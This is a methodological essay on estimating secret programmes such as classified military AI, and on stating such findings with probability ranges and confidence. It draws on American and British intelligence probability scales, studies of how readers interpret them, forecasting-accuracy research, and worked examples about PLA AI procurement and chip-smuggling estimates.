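Outsiders can check their estimates of a secret number mainly for years when the government wanted to publish it. The United States released its warhead count at the start of a 2010 conference on the nuclear treaty, where it wanted to show how far it had disarmed, and released the next one in 2014 as another treaty meeting opened. The Trump administration then refused to release the number for three years. A government willing to publish also tends to leave more evidence to estimate from, so outsiders' success with American warheads probably overstates how well they do with closed states.

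Spectacular failures bias the record in the other direction, because they get official inquiries and estimates that turn out to be about right do not. Iraq's weapons were the subject of several inquiries because the United States had gone to war over them, and inspectors could search the country only because an army had occupied it.

The accepted account of a secret programme may be incomplete even after the programme is exposed. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that nearly everything outsiders know about the Soviet germ programme came from scientists on its civilian side. The military's documents are still secret, and the officers who ran the programme have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or was meant for attack. If they worked on something worse than the scientists described, the accepted account still understates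 the programme.

The truth can also take decades to become public. Britain kept its method of public-key encryption secret for 24 years. If a secret AI system from 2026 stays hidden as long, nobody will be able to check today's estimates of it until 2050.

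## How to state a finding and its confidence

Analysts often fail to distinguish a claim's probability, which is how likely it is to be true, from their confidence, which is how good the evidence for that judgement is. Readers depend on the analyst to state both, because it may be decades before anyone can check an estimate of a secret AI system.

### Likely claims on thin evidence

An analyst might put the chance that a certain large army secretly runs language models on a few thousand advanced chips at 70 per cent, and the chance that Huawei's site at Horinger matches the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 at less than 5 per cent. The first estimate rests almost entirely on general reasoning, because any large army has a motive and could download the models. The second rests on pictures of the cooling equipment, the size of the substation and Huawei's chip output, which all point the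 same way. One leaked inventory could move the first estimate to 10 or 99 per cent, but it's hard to think of a single document that would change the second much.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser give two simpler cases in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017). The chance of drawing an ace from a shuffled pack is only one in 13, yet nobody doubts the figure. An estimate that a candidate has a 50 per cent chance of winning may come from a rigorous study of a tied race or from someone who has not looked into the race.

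They also recount a case where the difference affected a president's decision. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed George W. Bush about a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Analysts were virtually certain that its purpose was military. But they had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a bomb, so Hayden offered only low confidence that a weapons programme existed. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy required an imminent threat and the evidence was too weak to show one. Israel destroyed the site later that year. If Hayden had said only "95 per cent", Bush would not have known about the gap in the evidence, while "low confidence" alone might have made him think that the analysts doubted the claim.

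### The American and British scales

American intelligence agencies have had common rules for stating findings and confidence since 2007. The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). The director of national intelligence last approved them in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* page. The amendments since 2015 mainly concern annual training and the ombuds who hears complaints about bias, and the probability scale is unchanged. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (24 March 2025) sets out a "Probability Yardstick" and a separate rating for confidence.

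| American term | Range | British term | Range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
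| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

An American analyst who estimates a 40 per cent chance should write "unlikely", while a British analyst should write "realistic possibility", which sounds much more worrying. The British scale has no term for exactly 50 per cent, or for estimates in its other gaps, such as between 20 and 25 per cent, so an analyst whose estimate falls in a gap has to choose the term above or below it. The American ranges share endpoints, so 20 per cent could be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely".

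American analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The rule prevents sentences such as "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", which a hurried reader could misread as a warning that an attack is likely.

The American rules on sources suit public evidence well. Analysts have to describe what affects a source's quality, including its access to the facts, its motives, its age and the possibility of deception. They should separate information, assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name developments that would change the judgement. The British rules are slightly looser on assumptions. Under the standards of PHIA, the office responsible for Britain's yardstick, analysts "may" say when an assumption is the lynchpin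 of a judgement.

Outsiders don't have to follow these rules, and official use doesn't prove that they work. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that prestigious insiders shaped such norms without testing them systematically, and that some may make analysis worse. Researchers have since tested one part of the rules, the standard words for probability, fairly thoroughly.

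### How readers interpret the words

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight statements from real American intelligence reports. Each statement contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Readers gave the lowest, highest and best-guess percentages they thought the writer meant. The researchers then measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official range for that phrase.

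Without guidance, the average overlap was 32 per cent. A link to the official table raised it only to 39 per cent, partly because fewer than half the readers opened the table. When the range appeared in brackets straight after the word, as in "likely (55–80%)", the overlap was 66 per cent.

The scoring was a little harsh on readers who gave a narrow range. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60 to 75 per cent was entirely within the official range, but scored only 60 per cent for covering 15 of its 25 points. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, rescored the answers without that penalty and got 51 per cent with no guidance and 82 per cent with brackets. The measured level of understanding therefore depends on the scoring method, but readers did much better with brackets under both.

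Trained readers also misread probability terms, at least in a second language. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets on mostly British terms. Their median reading of "remote chance" was 30 per cent, with individual answers from 5 to 65, though the term is supposed to mean at most 5 per cent. They put "highly unlikely" at 10 per cent, reversing the order of the two terms, and "realistic possibility" at 60 per cent. The sample is small, and native speakers might do better, but people all over the world read English-language reports about classified AI.

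Readers may also treat a confidence rating as a change to the probability itself. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments, with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Confidence ratings mainly moved people's whole estimate up or down, when low confidence should have widened the range of probabilities they considered plausible. This happened with experts as well as laypeople. A reader who is told that something is likely, with low confidence, may conclude that it isn't very likely.

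### Analysts who used numbers

The best evidence that analysts can use numerical probabilities accurately comes from Canada. From 2005 to 2011, analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat attached probabilities from 0/10 to 10/10 to their forecasts, such as "It is very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would launch an offensive war within six months. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 of these forecasts against events. In 94 per cent of them, the analysts had given a probability above 50 per cent to something that happened or below 50 per cent to something that did not.

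The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074. They were mainly too cautious, and would have scored better if they had said 90 per cent instead of 75 and 100 instead of 90. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts that were too vague to grade, but counting those as forecasts of 50 per cent only worsened the score to 0.097.

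The numbers appeared only in internal drafts, so the customers never saw them. Using words may not have made the forecasts less accurate. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, researchers translated 2,013 forecasts from words into numbers, and these were also well calibrated and too cautious. The practical advantage of writing down numbers is that an analyst can later check how good the forecasts were.

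Other officials do far worse. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They made 63,130 judgements, mostly on current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time. Those who used words did little better, and 32 per cent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. The average Brier score was 0.280, worse than they would have scored by answering 50 per cent to every question. Officials who first read for two minutes about earlier participants' overconfidence scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest, a real improvement but still worse than answering 50 per cent every time.

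The two records conflict less than they seem to. The officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions quickly and alone. The Canadians worked on subjects they knew, and managers reviewed their judgements and often consulted other experts. People also tend to be more overconfident on harder questions, and Friedman's questions may have been hard.

People who study classified AI work slowly and can have colleagues review their work, as the Canadian forecasters did. But their questions are mostly about present facts, like those in the survey, and they seldom learn the answers. Friedman advises treating a 90 per cent judgement as closer to 60 per cent. Applied as a general rule, that would have made the Canadian forecasts much less accurate, and Mandel and Barnes warn against applying one organisation's correction to another.

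It's better for analysts to measure their own bias by scoring predictions related to hidden capability, since they can't score their estimates of the capability itself. For example, they could predict whether the US Army will have named the winner of its ECHOTRIBBLE contract by March, or whether a data centre will have a roof by June. Fifty such predictions would give a rough idea of whether the things an analyst calls 90 per cent likely happen 90 per cent of the time or only 60.

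A second, quicker check is to get a separate estimate of the opposite. An analyst who has estimated the chance that an army has fielded a system can ask a colleague, who hasn't seen the answer, for the chance that it hasn't. The two should add up to 100 per cent. Friedman asked half of the officials how likely one thing was and the other half how likely the opposite was, for example whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or the reverse. Across 280 questions, the two averages added up to 110 per cent, so the officials slightly overestimated the chance of whatever the question proposed.

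### Words or numbers

In 1961 American military planners gave the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30 per cent chance of success. Their written advice to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance". Its author thought people would take that to mean "not too good", but Kennedy found it encouraging.

Nearly all intelligence organisations still express probability in words rather than numbers. Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, date these organisations' policies on communicating it to the aftermath of the Iraq war. The British government's reason for using words is that a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise, since most judgements don't rest on quantitative data. Experts in other fields share this concern, according to *Communicating Uncertainty* in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

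Giving a range addresses the worry that numbers sound too precise. "Between 55 and 80 per cent" is as precise as "likely" on the American scale, and more people understand it. In Irwin and Mandel's experiments, most participants, including most of the analysts, found numbers more informative, although the analysts were about evenly split on which format they preferred. Wintle and colleagues report that staff in the Canadian unit at first resisted numbers because they might look like scientific measurements, but later got used to them. They also report that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgements.

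An analyst should always give both the probability word and its numerical range, and use a narrower range than the official one if the evidence allows it. A figure like "62 per cent" suggests a calculation, so a judgement made without one should have a round number.

### What "low, moderate, high" leaves out

Friedman and Zeckhauser think a single confidence rating mixes up three things: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how much the answer might change with more work.

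Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate this with the search for Osama bin Laden. In the autumn of 2010, officials told President Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and Obama asked them to find out more. By the spring they had run out of workable ways to do so, and every week of delay raised the risk that the people in the compound would leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the prospect of learning more was the only important part of the uncertainty that had changed when Obama ordered the raid. The evidence was still circumstantial and the experts still disagreed, so a rating of "low confidence" would have been the same in the autumn and the spring.

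Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, cite an account of the disagreement in which the leader of the CIA's team put the chance at 95 per cent, most people were at about 80, and some were as low as 30 or 40. Obama reportedly struggled with how to interpret this. Michael Morell, then the agency's deputy director, said 60. When Obama asked why his figure was so much lower, Morell explained that the failure over Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial cases, while the counterterrorism officers had recently had a run of successes. That explanation was probably more useful to Obama than any of the percentages.

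To test whether people can use the three-part version, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 officials at the US National War College short scenarios, such as a raid to free hostages who had a 60 or 75 per cent chance of being in a certain building. They also told the officials whether there was much reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether more investigation could change the estimate. All three affected how the officials judged the proposed action. In a second test, 1,000 people recruited online could tell the three apart when they made political forecasts.

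This seems to contradict Irwin and Mandel, who found that readers confuse confidence with probability. The most likely explanation is that Irwin and Mandel's participants saw a term such as "low confidence", while the officials read a sentence about what was uncertain. If that is right, the label causes the confusion, and a short explanation would prevent it. Britain already requires a rating of high, moderate or low to come with a statement of the source of the uncertainty and, where possible, a way to reduce it.

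Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that confidence, as well as probability, matters in public decisions, because officials have to justify harm to others and choose between acting now and waiting. They accept that it doesn't matter in bets, where standard decision theory values a 70 per cent chance the same whether it rests on a thousand documents or on a hunch. Some people would drop confidence altogether for that reason, but publishing is a decision of the kind officials face. A newspaper can't justify accusing a company of arming a foreign military just because similar companies usually do.

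### What a finding should contain

A finding about a secret programme is complete when a reader can tell what the evidence does and does not establish. The table lists what a complete finding needs and the kind of mistake each item prevents.

| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The stage the evidence reaches, from intention to effect | A request for bids turns into a weapon in service |
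| The date the evidence describes | Maven's test scores from about 2023 pass for today's |
| The number of independent origins | Six Israeli officers, quoted by two outlets, look like two investigations |
| What the sources could not have shown | Clean inspections of Iraq's declared uranium pass for proof that there was no secret plant |
| The likely direction of bias | Newcomers seem to win more of the PLA's work than they do |
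| Lower and upper limits | Readers take a best guess for a measurement |
| The assumption that matters most | Nobody notices that a smuggling total depends on a guess about how much smuggling comes to light |
| What would change the judgement | Analysts treat failed searches as proof of good hiding |

A short news story has no room for all eight. The stage and the date take only a few words and prevent the worst errors, so a reporter should cut them last.

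### Rewriting a claim about the PLA

Suppose a headline reads "China's military has AI that targets American warships". CSET studied the PLA's requests for bids and reported a particular emphasis on detecting American ships and submarines. The Zhousidun pictures of American destroyers also look relevant, but nobody has linked whoever posted them to the PLA. The headline needs four changes to match this evidence.

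| Change | The claim now reads |
|---|---|
| The stage: a request shows what a buyer wants | "The PLA wants AI that targets American warships" |
| The task: finding a ship is only part of targeting it | "The PLA wants AI that helps it detect American ships and submarines" |
| The date | "In 2023 and 2024 the PLA wanted AI to help it detect American ships and submarines" |
| The origin: one team's reading of documents that are no longer online | "In 2023 and 2024, according to CSET's reading of its requests for bids, the PLA wanted AI to help it detect American ships and submarines" |

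The last version is almost certainly true. The documents support it, and any navy in China's position would want such a thing.

Most readers will want to know whether the PLA is using such a system, and answering that takes some guesswork. At the invented success rates used earlier, between 12 and 50 of every 100 Chinese requests lead to a fielded system. If the PLA issued five separate requests for ship detection, the chance that at least one succeeded would be between 47 and 97 per cent. The chance would be lower if a single problem, such as a shortage of good pictures of American ships, could make them all fail. It would be higher if the PLA also bought such systems without advertising, as it probably does for important ones. "Likely" is a fair summary, with low confidence because every rate is a guess.

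The lower limit is the crude detector that the Berkeley researchers trained on the Zhousidun pictures. Nothing public sets an upper limit.

A full statement could then read:

> It is almost certain (95–99 per cent) that in 2023 and 2024 the PLA asked companies for AI to help it detect American ships and submarines, although this rests on one research team's reading of documents that are no longer online. It is likely (55–80 per cent) that at least one PLA unit was using such software by December 2026, but the evidence is thin. Nobody has published proof of a system in use, and the estimate relies on an outsider's guess at how often the PLA's requests succeed. The public record probably leaves out the most important purchases, and it does not show how accurate any such system is or whether one guides weapons. Anyone could have built a crude detector from public pictures by 2024. The estimate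 would rise if a notice appeared for maintaining the software or training its operators, and fall if a new request appeared to develop the same thing.

That statement takes about 150 words instead of eight, so someone will shorten it. The analyst should do so before an editor does, using a sentence that remains true when quoted alone: "China's military has sought AI to detect American ships, but whether it works is unknown."

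### How published studies state their limits

Published studies often state their limits clearly in one place and omit them in another. CSET's study of contract awards described the growth in PLA procurement cautiously on one page and called it significant on the next, so the finding a reader takes away depends on which page they read. The 1956 estimate of Soviet bombers likewise left its uncertainties out of the summary. CSET did better in its study of requests for bids, where it gave no percentages because many requests were too vague to sort.

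Epoch AI publishes intervals, which makes its claims easier to test. It calls a smuggling total above 300,000 H100e "almost certain", which means at least 95 per cent on the American scale, but each of its two simulations alone supports only "very likely". Readers could not have found that difference without the intervals.

Headlines also tend to omit intervals. Epoch puts Horinger's share of Colossus 2's computing power at 7 per cent, but its interval for Horinger implies a range of about 3 to 13 per cent, even if the figure for Colossus 2 is exactly right. "About a tenth or less" would have been nearly as short and harder to prove wrong.

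### Does so much hedging make a finding useless?

In the Canadian study, 16 per cent of the forecasts had no number because the unit thought their wording, such as "could" and "might", was too vague to translate into one. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers couldn't be scored clearly either, usually because the analyst hadn't said precisely what would happen. A claim that the PLA "could be developing" something is similarly vague, because no future event would show it to be wrong.

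Limits can exclude possibilities even when the exact value is unknown. China's plutonium supply ruled out 3,000 warheads, although nobody knew the true number, and Horinger is smaller than Colossus 2 on every assumption that Epoch's evidence allows. The Canadian analysts were cautious, but few of their forecasts fell between 40 and 60 per cent.

A minister who must decide on export controls this week can't do much with a range so wide that it excludes nothing, such as "between 0 and 100 per cent". The analyst should still give a best guess, labelled as one, and say which piece of evidence would narrow the range most. In some cases the useful finding is that no public evidence will narrow it and the minister should ask the intelligence agencies.

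### Do precise intervals hide guesses?

An interval can make a guess look like a measurement. Epoch's interval for smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and most of its width comes from a guessed detection rate. If that guess is wrong, the true number may lie outside the interval far more often than one time in ten, and nobody has a set of similar estimates with known answers to check this against.

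Replacing the number with a phrase like "large-scale smuggling" would not help, because the phrase depends on the same guess about how much smuggling is detected and hides it better. Epoch at least published its guess, so a critic can replace it. The remedy is to put the guess next to the result, as in "about 600,000 if a quarter of smuggling comes to light, 1.5 million if a tenth does, and 190,000 if four-fifths does". A reader who knows something about customs enforcement can then choose among the estimates.

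It also helps to report the wider range that remains without the assumption, as Manski's approach does. Readers can then compare the two ranges and see how much of the precision comes from the assumption.
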